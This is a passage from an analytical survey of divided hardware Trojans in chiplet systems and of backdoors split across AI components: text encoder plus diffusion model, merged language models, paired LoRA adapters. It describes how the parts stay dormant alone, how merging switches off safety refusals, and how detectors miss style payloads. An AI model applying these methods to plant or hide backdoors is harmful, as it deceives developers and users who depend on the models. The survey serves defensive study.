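All this assumes that different vendors do not collude. If X and Y did, they would control both copies of the wheel-speed task and could return the same wrong speed, so the comparison would not detect the error. The rules also permit X's wheel-speed core to send data to Y's skid core, so two halves of a Trojan could communicate over an approved route. Comparing results would still expose a wrong skid estimate from Y, because Z supplies the other copy, but it would not expose a Trojan that leaves every result correct and only leaks information.

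The two rules may leave gaps even when vendors don't collude. Wang, Yao and colleagues reported that secret communication was still possible under the earlier rules and proposed another type of rule to prevent it (*Security-Driven Task Scheduling for Multiprocessor System-on-Chips with Performance Constraints*, 2018). Sun's group still used only the original two rules.

The more ordinary obstacle is that the chip has to do all its work twice and the designer has to buy from more companies. Sun and colleagues cut energy use to about a third of that of existing solutions by matching vendors and speeds to tasks, but this doesn't help a designer who can't find enough vendors. According to *SS3* (Yao, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the vendors of any particular block are always limited, and buying from several can be so expensive that such protection is impossible in practice. Its method therefore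 plans the tasks around the vendors that are available.

### When different vendors share a supplier

Vendor diversity can also fail because the vendors are less independent than they look. In *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration*, Shayan, Basu and Karri (2020) consider vendor diversity for chiplets mounted on an interposer, a base layer that carries the wiring between them. A buyer might compare the outputs of two chiplets from different companies, but both companies may have licensed the same circuit block or used the same foundry. Shayan, Basu and Karri rate the arrangement as safe only if the block vendors, the chiplet vendors and the foundries are all different.

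A shared supplier could also be the easiest source of a divided Trojan. A block vendor whose designs are used in two chiplets could put part of the Trojan in each without either chiplet company knowing, and so could a foundry that makes both. The multi-core chips that Sun's group studied have this weakness because one foundry makes the whole die, whichever vendors designed its cores.

The buyer can't necessarily rely on the vendor's description of the circuit either. Shayan and colleagues note that a dishonest chiplet vendor could deliver a clean description with a chiplet that contains a Trojan. Checking the description would then not reveal the Trojan.

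The proposed defence is to compare chiplets that do the same job in different ways. For instance, a buyer who needs an arithmetic unit for 8-bit numbers might duplicate it with a larger chiplet that can do the same calculations. To fool the comparison, an attacker would have to put the same Trojan in both, and its trigger could use only the inputs they share. In this example, the trigger in the larger chiplet becomes far less rare, from one input in 2^233 to one in 2^60.

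That is an enormous change, but it is of little use to someone testing at random, because going through 2^60 inputs at a billion per second would take about 36 years. In a second example, the buyer builds the duplicate from two smaller chiplets. The trigger in the original unit can then be no rarer than one input in 2^14, or 16,384, so an ordinary test would very likely hit it. This design runs more slowly and needs more wiring on the interposer. The defence works only against a Trojan that has to appear in both versions, so it does not directly address one that needs parts in two chiplets doing different jobs.

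### NIST's ranking of colluding suppliers

In the NIST white paper on collusion, Rekhi and colleagues rate the Trojan threat from combinations of dishonest parties on a scale from 0 to 10. Collusion among the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer rates 10. The rating falls to 8 if only the designer and integrator collude, and to 6 if only the integrator and manufacturer do, because Rekhi and colleagues consider a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer.

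A score of 8 is worse than a score of 6, but the scale does not specify by how much. Rekhi's group left this open because one analyst may care about how long an attack takes and another about how likely it is to succeed. They invite analysts to build more detailed scales of their own.

The scale also concerns a different kind of collusion from that in a divided Trojan. The paper argues that more colluding parties will insert more Trojans, so at least one is more likely to escape detection. Each of those Trojans can work alone, whereas a divided Trojan works only if every part escapes detection.

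Suppose inspectors find 90% of Trojans, and three colluders each insert a complete one. If the inspections are independent, the chance that at least one Trojan escapes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the colluders instead each insert one part of a single Trojan, and inspectors find each part with the same 90% probability, the chance that all three parts escape is only 0.1%, compared with 10% for one undivided Trojan. Each part would need about a 46% chance of escaping to match that 10%. Dividing a Trojan therefore helps the attackers only if the parts are much harder to find than a whole Trojan would be.

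Removing a colluder lowers the threat by a few points on the NIST scale, but it stops a divided Trojan from working at all if that colluder was the only source of a necessary part. The paper's other case study, on stealing a design, is closer to this kind of cooperation because its colluders contribute different knowledge and access. Rekhi and colleagues leave the integration of several dies in one package to future work.

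### Chiplets from several companies

Packages that mix chiplets from independent companies are still rare. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, write that in nearly all existing chiplet systems, one company designs all the chiplets and another manufactures them. They expect mixing to become much more common soon because it would save so much money. For now, an attacker who wants to spread a Trojan over chiplets from independent companies has few products to target, but one designer or one foundry may have access to every chiplet in a package.

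The change would bring in many more parties. Halder and Ray say tampering could occur at chiplet designers, block vendors, foundries, the interposer maker, the package assembler or distributors. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) also describes a wider set of potentially untrusted actors, and mentions recent studies of covert channels between dies. Such channels matter here because the parts of a divided Trojan need some way to affect each other.

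Most recent chiplet research, however, concerns one bad chiplet that attacks its neighbours. Chiplets with processor cores often keep their own copies of shared data and exchange messages to keep the copies consistent. *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (Chacon, Williams and colleagues, 2022) showed that a Trojan in one chiplet could exploit this process to change data that the chiplet does not own and has never accessed. The attack affects other chiplets, but the whole Trojan is in one chiplet, so cleaning up any other would not disable it.

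Williams and colleagues propose putting monitors in the interposer to check messages passing between chiplets, which requires no changes to the chiplets. If a chiplet requests memory it has no permission to use, the monitor blocks the request or stops the system. In tests on a 64-core design, checking the consistency messages slowed programs by about 4% on average.

The monitors seem a strong defence against a chiplet that tries to access forbidden memory. It is less clear whether they would stop two altered chiplets from exchanging a signal through memory both are allowed to use, since they mainly enforce permissions. They also have no control over heat.

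The defence also depends on a trustworthy interposer. Williams's group considers this realistic because interposers can use older manufacturing processes, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, which a trusted domestic factory could handle. Talukdar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Heterogeneous 2.5D ICs Against IP Theft through Dynamic Interposer Obfuscation*, allow for a worse case, where the makers of the chiplets and of the interposer collude. Their paper is about design theft and does not test a Trojan, but the same collusion could put the monitors under the attacker's control.

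The hardware that runs AI models may face these problems too. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026), large language models move their weights between processors and memory in highly predictable patterns. A malicious chiplet might use those patterns to work out a model's structure or steal its weights. Existing studies cover such attacks on single-die systems, and the paper calls the lack of work on packages that combine chiplets from several vendors a critical gap.

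### Whether it has happened

No case of a hardware Trojan divided between dies or suppliers is publicly known. Even ordinary hardware Trojans had "not been reported in the wild" by January 2023, according to *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency. The chiplet papers of 2025 and 2026 describe possible attacks and defences, not incidents.

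The NIST paper cites a 2018 news report that Chinese spies had put microchips into servers used by Apple, Amazon and others. The companies denied this. The alleged attack involved extra chips added to circuit boards, not a Trojan inside a die.

The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful Trojan would be hard to notice. But an attacker also has simpler options. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who replaces one standard gate in a finished design with another. One person with access to the files, perhaps a foundry employee, could do this without help from the rest of the factory. That person would have little reason to divide a Trojan unless the buyer inspected individual dies well enough to find a whole one.

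## A backdoor divided between a text encoder and a diffusion model

Dividing a backdoor between two AI components takes much less organisation than dividing a Trojan between two dies, because one person can alter both files and upload them. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor divided between the text encoder and the diffusion model of Stable Diffusion. When both altered parts were present, a trigger in the prompt made the generator produce the picture chosen by the attacker, but the same prompt gave an ordinary picture when the altered text encoder was replaced with a clean one.

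The paper first appeared in November 2024, and the researchers later revised it to add more model combinations and tests with two more detectors. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference, and no one seems to have published a reply. Jiang's staff page at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) lists 19 of his more than 50 papers, but not this one.

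### What each part does

On ordinary prompts, the altered text encoder behaves like a clean one. For "a red fox beside a fallen tree", it produces nearly the same embedding as a clean encoder would. If the prompt contains the trigger, it produces an embedding that a clean encoder would not. The altered diffusion model also works normally until it receives that embedding, and then it draws the attacker's image.

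Only the unusual embedding links the two parts. The encoder contains no information about the attacker's image, and the diffusion model contains none about which prompts trigger the backdoor. An inspector who discovered the encoder's half might learn that certain prompts produce odd embeddings, but not what image those embeddings are meant to produce.

The researchers used two main payloads. One is a fixed cartoon that appears whatever else the prompt asks for. The other changes the style, so that the picture still shows what the user requested but looks like a Van Gogh painting.

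The backdoor has three design goals. Ordinary prompts should still produce varied pictures of good quality. A triggered prompt should produce the attacker's intended result when the altered text encoder and the altered diffusion model are used together. If either is paired with a clean version of the other, the backdoor should stay dormant.

### One attacker prepares both parts

Jiang and colleagues assume that a single malicious provider trains both the text encoder and the diffusion model and releases them on an open platform. The victim is a developer who downloads the two separately and combines them, perhaps because the encoder supports a particular language and the diffusion model produces a particular style. The attack needs no collusion between suppliers. The closest case in the chip industry is a vendor whose circuit blocks end up in two different chiplets.

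This attacker needs more access than the attacker in Chen and colleagues' study, who can alter one or more text encoders but nothing else in the generator. The extra access gives more control over the picture, because a backdoor in the encoder alone can only steer the diffusion model towards things it can already generate, while an altered diffusion model can reproduce a specific image exactly.

The victim also has to choose both altered files. If 1 in 100 developers picked the altered encoder and, independently, 1 in 100 picked the altered diffusion model, only 1 in 10,000 would have the working backdoor. A provider could raise that share by recommending the files as a matching pair, but that would make the connection between them easier to notice. The researchers present the narrow reach as an advantage because the attacker can target developers who want a particular combination. They did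 not study how often developers would choose both parts.

Dividing the backdoor added little computing time. According to the revised paper, altering the two parts side by side took 63 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 51 minutes for the diffusion model alone and 176 minutes for a backdoor trained into the whole generator at once.

### Results with both parts altered

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts from a standard collection of captioned photographs. To check the output against the fixed cartoon, the researchers measured structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The joined generator scored 0.944 with one trigger and 0.948 with the other, so its pictures were almost exact copies of the cartoon.

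A style has no single correct picture to compare against, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the Van Gogh style. It found the style in about 94% of the pictures generated with either trigger.

Two further measures show whether the backdoor harmed ordinary use. FID compares generated pictures, as a group, with real photographs (lower is better). The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt (higher is better). The table combines results from both versions of the paper, with the cartoon as the payload.

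| Text encoder | Diffusion model | FID, ordinary prompts | CLIP score, ordinary prompts | Similarity to the cartoon, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 17.12 | 26.85 | Not reported |
| Altered | Clean | 17.44 | 26.52 | Not reported |
| Clean | Altered | 17.51 | 26.64 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Altered | Altered | 17.69–17.77 | 26.17–26.24 | 0.94–0.95 |

The altered generators are slightly worse on both measures, but the differences are too small to reveal the backdoor. The revised paper reports two FID values for what appears to be the same joined generator, 17.69 in one table and 18.24 in another. These differ by about as much as the clean generator's FID differs from 17.69.

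The choice of models matters more. In the revised paper, the researchers repeated the cartoon test with three text encoders and three diffusion models, which make nine pairs:

| Diffusion model | Original CLIP encoder | Openjourney encoder | Anime encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.948 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Waifu Diffusion 1.4 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.927 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

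The similarity to the cartoon stayed between 0.93 and 0.96, and FID ranged from 17.6 to 19.3. A developer who saw a slightly worse FID after swapping a component would have no reason to suspect a backdoor, because harmless customisation could easily have the same effect.

These models are closely related, however. Waifu Diffusion is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 retrained on anime, and the other two encoders are retrained versions of CLIP, the encoder that Stable Diffusion normally uses. Their embeddings are similar enough for people to swap the parts, and that similarity probably helps the backdoor too. The researchers do not say whether they altered each of the six models once and then mixed them, or prepared each pair together. Only the first method would show that half of a backdoor made for one partner model also works with another.

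All the generators in these tests also have a single, fairly small text encoder. In a newer generator with several encoders, an unusual embedding from one encoder might have less influence, because the diffusion model would also receive normal embeddings from the others. Nobody seems to have tested a divided backdoor in such a generator, or in one that uses a large language model as its encoder.

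### Results with one clean part

In the dormancy test, Jiang and colleagues joined a clean text encoder to the altered diffusion model and used prompts with the trigger. The experiment with four programmable chips had no comparable test. The similarity to the cartoon fell from about 0.95 to between 0.10 and 0.12. Unrelated pictures seldom score exactly 0, so the backdoor probably had no effect.

For the change of style, the classifier still labelled 5% of the pictures with one trigger and 9% with the other as Van Gogh. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers did not report how often it applies that label to pictures from a clean generator. Its accuracy was above 98%, so if half of its test pictures were ordinary, it mislabelled fewer than 4% of those as Van Gogh. The higher rates here might mean that the altered diffusion model had shifted slightly towards the style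 even without the unusual embedding, or the new pictures may have been harder to classify. Either way, more than 90% of the triggered pictures did not show the style.

The evidence is weaker for the opposite combination, an altered text encoder with a clean diffusion model. The researchers state that the backdoor stays dormant there too, and sample pictures in the revised paper support this. But neither version of the paper gives a score for the effect of a triggered prompt. The FID and CLIP score in the table come from ordinary prompts, which would not set off the backdoor anyway.

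A more useful test would compare the picture with the one a fully clean generator would draw from the same prompt and starting noise. Measuring similarity to the cartoon would not be enough, because a clean diffusion model has never learned the cartoon and could hardly produce it. When the prompt contains the trigger, the altered encoder still produces its unusual embedding, and the clean diffusion model has to draw from it. If the fox came out distorted or the tree disappeared, a tester could see that something was wrong with the encoder even though the attacker's image never appeared. The sample pictures suggest that no such damage occurs, but there are too few to show how often it might.

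### Bias, advertising and several backdoors at once

A cartoon that replaces the user's picture is easy to notice, so the researchers also tried payloads that someone might have a reason to use. Requests for a doctor produced white men, requests for a dog produced bloody scenes, and requests for an electric car produced cars with a Tesla logo. For the revised paper, the researchers generated 100 pictures of each kind and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge them. The attack success rates were 97% for the doctors, 98% for the violent scenes and 94% for the logos.

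The 97% should be compared with the clean model's score on the same question, which the paper does not give. GPT-4o had to decide only whether the doctor was white, and a clean model draws some white doctors too. The paper does show a varied set of doctors from the clean model.

These payloads also differ from the rare-trigger backdoors described earlier because they act on everyday requests. Anyone who tested the joined generator on ordinary prompts would soon see the effect, although they might mistake the white doctors for the accidental bias that image generators often have. If the backdoor is dormant in each part, someone who tested one part with a clean partner on the same prompts would see nothing unusual. The researchers did not report dormancy results for these three payloads.

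One generator can hold several of these backdoors. Jiang and colleagues inserted up to ten, each with its own trigger, and found that picture quality and the strength of the effect declined only slightly.

They also suggest that someone could use the method harmlessly, to hide a secret picture in the two files so that only a person with both files and the trigger can display it. The revised paper does not claim that this works better than existing ways of hiding images.

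### How T2IShield and UFID work

Jiang and colleagues first tried the detector ONION, an older filter that uses a language model to find and remove words that look out of place in a prompt. Its removal rate was 12% to 31%, depending on the trigger and the strictness of the filter. At the strictest setting, the pictures became clearly worse, with FID rising to about 23, probably because the filter also removed useful words. ONION examines only the prompt, so it does not depend on how the attacker divided the backdoor.

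For the revised paper, the researchers added two detectors made for image generators. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of a backdoor inside the diffusion model as it generates a picture. For each piece of the prompt, the model calculates an attention map, which records how strongly that piece affects each area of the picture. In the fox example, the map for "fox" should be strongest where the fox is, and the map for "tree" should be strongest somewhere else. A trigger that controls the whole picture makes the maps resemble each other.

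T2IShield can measure this resemblance in two ways. The simpler one, called FTT, calculates how far the maps are from their average:

F = (1/L) × Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

L is the number of pieces in the prompt, Mᵢ is the map for piece i, M̄ is the average map, and the double bars give the size of the difference. If all the maps were identical, F would be 0. FTT flags a prompt when F falls below a threshold. The other method, CDA, measures how the maps vary together and uses a classifier trained on clean and triggered examples.

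Detector studies often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged prompts that really contain a trigger, and recall (R) is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Wang and colleagues tested T2IShield on one backdoor in the text encoder and another in the diffusion model. Its two detection methods, FTT and CDA, had average F1 scores of 86.5% and 88.9%. Each check took about a hundredth of a second but required access to the model's internal calculations.

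T2IShield can also search for the trigger. It generates a picture from half of the prompt, keeps whichever half still gives the suspicious result, and repeats this until one piece remains. It then edits the model so that this piece no longer triggers the backdoor, which reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 1% in the original tests. The revised paper on the divided backdoor covers only the detection step, so it is unknown whether the search and repair would work against that backdoor.

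*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) needs no access to the model's internals. It adds unrelated phrases to a prompt, generates a picture from each version and measures how similar the pictures are. Adding "Iron Man" to the fox prompt should change a clean generator's picture considerably. If a backdoor always produces the same cartoon, the extra words make little difference, and UFID flags the prompt because its pictures are too similar. But every check requires several extra pictures. The test on the divided backdoor used 15 variations of each prompt.

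In its original tests on text-to-image generators, UFID averaged 82% to 85% precision and 84% to 85% recall. Guan and colleagues warn that it performs less well when the pictures a backdoor produces are as varied as clean ones.

### Good at finding a fixed image, poor at finding a style

The test on the divided backdoor used 3,000 prompts, 60 of which contained the trigger. The F1 scores depended heavily on the payload:

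| Detector | Fixed cartoon | Van Gogh style |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 97.5% | 14.3% |
| T2IShield, CDA | 93.6% | 13.8% |
| UFID | 87.2% | 16.5% |

The cartoon replaces everything in the picture, which is what both detectors are designed to catch. A change of style leaves the fox and the tree in place, so the attention maps can look normal, and adding a phrase to the prompt still changes the picture's content.

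A detector would have an F1 score of 14.3% if it found 5 of the 60 triggered prompts and raised 5 false alarms, or if it found 10 and raised 70 false alarms. Neither detector would be much use to someone worried about a change of style.

The revised paper calls the backdoor highly stealthy against leading detectors, but the table supports that only for the style payload. Once the two parts are together, a divided backdoor appears to be about as easy to detect as an undivided one with a similar payload. In the same test, a backdoor confined to the text encoder scored 88.5% to 97.6% when it replaced the content of the prompt and 13.5% to 17.0% when it changed the style.

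The high scores may also overstate how well the detectors work. The test had 60 triggered prompts among 3,000, so FTT's F1 score of 97.5% corresponds to finding 59 of them with two false alarms. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported that FTT detected a text-encoder backdoor with a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 97.8%, in a test set with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. If the numbers were also equal for that backdoor, FTT wrongly flagged about 8% of clean prompts. In the later test, that rate would have produced about 230 false alarms and an F1 score of roughly 33%. The two papers may have used different kinds of clean prompts, but the gap is large. The contrast between the cartoon and the style is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

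### The detectors examined the joined generator

T2IShield and UFID can run only on a complete generator, because T2IShield uses attention maps that exist only while a diffusion model is processing an embedding, and UFID compares finished pictures. Their scores therefore do not show whether someone could have found either half of the backdoor before a developer joined the two parts. Jiang and colleagues did not search the weights of either part for signs of tampering or compare either part with a reference copy.

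The researchers made one measurement that involves only the text encoder. They calculated how similar its embeddings of the same prompt were with and without the trigger. The similarity was 0.93 for the divided backdoor, 0.83 for an earlier backdoor in the whole generator, and 0.26 for one in the text encoder alone. They conclude that their backdoor would be harder to detect by this method.

That conclusion is reasonable for this measure, but the measurement is a poor substitute for an inspection. It requires the trigger, which an inspector would not normally have. The researchers also give no value for a clean encoder, so it is unclear whether 0.93 is suspicious or normal for such a small change to a prompt. A single similarity score can miss a large change to a small part of the embedding.

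Judging by the published results, newer work on detectors has not tested the divided backdoor either. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025) proposed NaviT2I, a detector meant to address the wide variety of payloads that earlier defences handled badly. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares another new method with T2IShield, UFID, NaviT2I and a fourth detector. The comparison uses five backdoors and includes more recent generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, but none of the five is Jiang and colleagues' divided backdoor.

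## How a divided backdoor differs from other backdoors in bought models

Most published backdoors in downloaded models need only one altered part, but the cartoon backdoor that Jiang's group hid in Stable Diffusion needs two. A buyer might test a part before using it by joining it to clean partners. This test will expose a one-part backdoor if the tester happens on the right input, but even the right input will not expose a divided one.

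### An exact definition

Take a system with two parts. Let A and B be the clean versions and A* and B* the altered ones, and let r be the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended result. The backdoor is divided if r(A*, B*) is high and

r(A*, B) ≈ r(A, B*) ≈ r(A, B)

Each altered part, when paired with a clean partner, helps the attacker no more than a fully clean system does, even when the trigger is present. With three or more altered parts, the backdoor has to stay inactive when a clean copy replaces any one of them.

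The definition includes the clean system's own rate, r(A, B), because that rate is not always zero. A program that sorts tissue slides into "tumour" and "no tumour" will label many slides "no tumour" because they are healthy. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested an older backdoor meant to produce the "no tumour" label. By the usual count it succeeded on 57% of triggered slides, but it changed the answer on only about 2% of the slides that did show a tumour. A success rate near 50% in a two-way classifier can therefore mean that the backdoor is inactive, while 5% might be a real leak in an image generator that otherwise never draws the attacker's picture.

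These rates count only the result the attacker wanted. An altered part could have a low rate and still spoil the output in some other way whenever the trigger appears. Strict dormancy rules that out too, but few studies measure whether a part meets this stricter standard.

### When one altered part is enough

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) were the first to put backdoors into the text encoder of an image generator, in *Rickrolling the Artist*. When a prompt contains the trigger, their encoder produces the embedding of a different description, and a clean diffusion model draws that description as usual. In their example, a user who asks for boats on a lake gets a picture of the singer Rick Astley. Adding one such backdoor took less than two minutes.

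This backdoor does not meet the definition of a divided backdoor because it needs only the altered encoder and works even when the diffusion model is clean. Replacing the encoder would remove it.

The same holds for an attack on adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users load on top of a generator to add a subject or a style. In *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), a single altered adapter swapped one object for another in 99.8% of tests, and in 91.6% when four adapters were loaded together. The success rate of a backdoor that changed the style fell further, from 81.4% to 65.5%. The altered adapter worked without the others, and loading them weakened its effect.

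Dilution is a bigger obstacle in model merging, which makes one model by combining the weights of several. The models usually descend from the same base model, and each has had further training for its own task. In the simplest methods, every weight in the merged model is

merged = base + λ × (change 1 + change 2 + …)

Each change is the difference between one specialised model's weight and the base model's, and λ is a scaling factor. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in one specialised model and 0.50 in another, averaging the two specialised models gives 0.55, which removes half of the first model's change. Merging is popular because it needs no further training. One Qwen model on Hugging Face already has more than 160 merged models derived from it.

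Merging a backdoored model with others often disables the backdoor. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, found that existing backdoors in image classifiers succeeded less than 20% of the time once the altered model was merged with others. Their own attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time when one altered model was merged with clean ones.

The backdoor could also affect tasks unrelated to the attacker's model. Someone who contributes a model for recognising everyday objects might make the merged model read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, even though an honest supplier contributed the traffic-sign model. This can look like a divided backdoor because the harm appears in one supplier's task but comes from another's file. However, only one of the two files is altered.

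Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, did something similar with large language models. They merged one altered version of Llama-3-8B with two clean ones, using four methods, and the merged models gave the attacker's fixed answer to 91.8% to 100% of triggered inputs. The altered model on its own gave that answer every time. An older backdoor they also tested worked every time on its own but never after merging, which is the reverse of what a divided backdoor does.

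### MergeBackdoor

In 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues asked in *From Purity to Peril* whether merging several models that all seem harmless could produce a backdoored one. They call their method MergeBackdoor. Their conference slides compare the earlier attacks to sewage in beer, where one bad ingredient spoils the whole, and MergeBackdoor to Mentos dropped into Coke.

The researchers tested the attack on image classifiers, text classifiers and large language models. Half of the 12 datasets were pictures and half were text, and they included road signs, satellite photographs, film reviews and banking questions. Before merging, the attack success rate of each altered model was at the level of random guessing, which would be about 10% in a task with ten equally common classes. After merging, it was close to 100%. Both the altered models and the merged models were about as accurate on ordinary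 inputs as normally trained ones. The backdoor still worked when the researchers merged more than two models.

Wang's group also ran existing detectors on the models. Before merging, even the detectors given the most information about the attack could not reliably identify the altered models. The researchers advise checking the merged model, the only one in which the backdoor is active.

MergeBackdoor is the clearest published example of a divided backdoor in merged models, but it may not fully meet the definition. Wang and colleagues claim that each altered model is dormant when "used alone", while the definition requires it to be dormant when combined with clean partners. These tests differ for merging because a language model or classifier, unlike a text encoder, can run without a partner. A model that is dormant alone might still activate its backdoor when merged with a clean model.

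### Quiet alone, but active among clean models

An attack called SMOKE shows that the two tests can give different results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the group that wrote *Tuning Just Enough*) describe it in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*. They altered one language model and left the others clean. On its own, the altered model refused all 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. They then merged it with one or two clean models that the attack had not been prepared for. The merged models answered 86% to 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger, and at most 17.5% of those that did not.

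So a model can pass every test by itself and become dangerous when merged, yet not be part of a divided backdoor. Chen's group call this a one-sided backdoor and MergeBackdoor a multi-sided one. A tester who had the trigger could activate SMOKE by merging the suspect model with a clean related model, but the same test should not activate a multi-sided backdoor.

The group also ran BEAT, a detector for this type of backdoor, before and after merging. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it rates a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, so 50% is guessing. BEAT scored 50% to 57% on the altered models before merging and 94% to 100% on the merged ones. It scored 41% to 75% on the unaltered base models, which had no backdoor to find, so the small differences among the low scores mean little, but the jump after merging is far too large to be noise of that kind.

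Chen's group consider MergeBackdoor less realistic because it assumes that the attacker fully controls all the models. Getting a victim to choose both models is probably harder than controlling them, as with Jiang's two files. A one-sided backdoor avoids that difficulty.

### Two adapters that recognise each other

*LoRango* (2026) fits the definition best of the published cases. It uses two adapters for image generators, each useful on its own, for example for adding a style. When a user loads both, the generator draws something the user didn't request. The prompt needs no trigger, because the matching adapter serves as one.

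With both adapters loaded, the attack succeeded on 97.9% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% from the larger SDXL. With only one loaded, the rate was between 2.8% and 4.6%. The researchers also made four such pairs and ran each adapter with a partner from a different pair. The unwanted result then appeared in only 0.5% of cases, so the attack depends on loading two adapters that were made to match.

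A lone altered adapter is mostly dormant, but not completely. It produced the attacker's result in a few per cent of pictures, or about 80 to 140 in each set of 3,000. Clean adapters did so in 0.0%, so this is probably a real leak. In a separate test, the pictures from each altered adapter were on average almost identical to those from its clean counterpart, although an average can hide a few very different pictures. Jiang's study lacked this kind of comparison for its altered text encoder.

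The researchers saw the backdoor activate on two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, but this evidence is limited because they used only 20 samples for each condition. They credit an earlier attack, Colluding LoRA, with using the same principle to stop language models from refusing harmful requests.

### A pair that is not quiet enough

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanMerge, a borderline case. The attack alters two language models so that the model made by merging them loses much of its safety training. It needs no trigger in the prompt, so the merged model answers harmful requests from anyone.

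The merged models gave harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4% of a standard set of 520 harmful requests. Merging the unaltered versions of the same models gave 1.9% to 24.0%. But the altered models were not quiet by themselves:

| First model of each pair | Harmful answers, unaltered | Harmful answers, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 23.3% |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 23.1% |

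Li and colleagues describe the altered models as comparable to the originals. That is fair for Mistral, which was not very safe to begin with, but hard to accept for Llama 3, which went from about 5 harmful answers to about 121. Anyone who ran the same 520 requests on both the altered file and the original would notice the difference.

The high rates after merging may also overstate how well the attack would work in practice. When the researchers had not fixed the merging settings in advance, they tried different combinations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. A developer would instead choose settings that make the merged model useful.

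### Three encoders in one generator

Stable Diffusion 3 is a harder case for the definition because it has three text encoders: two versions of CLIP, called CLIP-L and CLIP-G, and the much larger T5-XXL. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues altered each encoder separately and then tried different combinations of altered and clean ones, always with a clean diffusion model. They wanted the smallest set that worked as well as altering all three, and the answer depended on what the attacker wanted to change:

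| Attacker's aim | Smallest set that matched all three | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one object | CLIP-G | 100% |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% |
| Replace the whole picture | All three | 98% |

The object-replacement attack is not a divided backdoor, because one altered encoder carries out the whole attack. It also shows that extra clean encoders don't necessarily weaken an attack. CLIP-G holds only about an eighth of the weights in the three encoders, but altering it alone was enough to replace every dog with whatever the attacker had chosen.

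The attack that replaces the whole picture is not a divided backdoor, although the study found that it needs all three encoders and that altering only one is insufficient. It needs all three only to reach the full 98% success rate. With both CLIP encoders altered and a clean T5-XXL, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time. In a divided backdoor, that clean encoder would have reduced the rate to that of a clean generator, which was 0%.

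The effects of the altered encoders seem to add up, rather than appear only when the encoders are combined. Each altered encoder pulls the picture towards the attacker's description, and a clean one pulls it back towards the user's. A buyer who gets one of the three from a safer source lowers the risk without removing it. The style and action results are harder to classify. Altering two encoders was enough to match the result of altering all three, but whether the backdoor is divided depends on whether one altered encoder has any effect by itself, and a search for the best-performing set is not designed to test that.

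An attack on the same generator, with the same three encoders, can therefore require altering one part or several, depending on the payload.

### Backdoors that wake when the buyer adapts the model

Some backdoors stay inactive until the buyer does something ordinary to the model, usually fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the buyer's own data. Jin and colleagues altered a single vision encoder, a model that turns images into numbers for later use. The trigger rarely worked on it as delivered. Fine-tuning the encoder on entirely clean data raised the attack success rate by an average of 57 percentage points, and to 97% in the best case.

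Earlier attacks of this type were fragile. The success rate of one fell from 99% to 0% if the buyer retrained all the layers of the model instead of only the last few. The new attack survives full retraining, but the attacker has to guess roughly what the buyer will use the model for. In one test, the attacker prepared the encoder with one collection of aerial photographs and the buyer fine-tuned it on another, and the trigger still made the model answer "parking lot" 94% of the time. Jin's group do not claim that the attack would work on an unrelated task.

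*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that works even when the buyer leaves the delivered weights unchanged. The buyer instead adapts an image model by learning a visual prompt, such as a border added to every picture. The backdoor needs both the learned prompt and the trigger. It succeeded on 98.66% of triggered pictures in one ten-class test. Without the prompt, the rate in one test was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The same article reports that two of the six defences the researchers tried rated every altered model as clean, and that there is no record of the attack in a deployed system.

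Both attacks resemble a divided backdoor in that a test on delivery finds nothing. BadBone also has two parts that must be combined, the model and the border, but the buyer makes the border from clean data. Under the definition, r(A*, B) is high, so one altered part is enough. The attacker has to distribute only one file instead of two, and buyers can look for the backdoor in the model they have adapted without considering which other supplier's file might complete it.

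### Triggers made of several words

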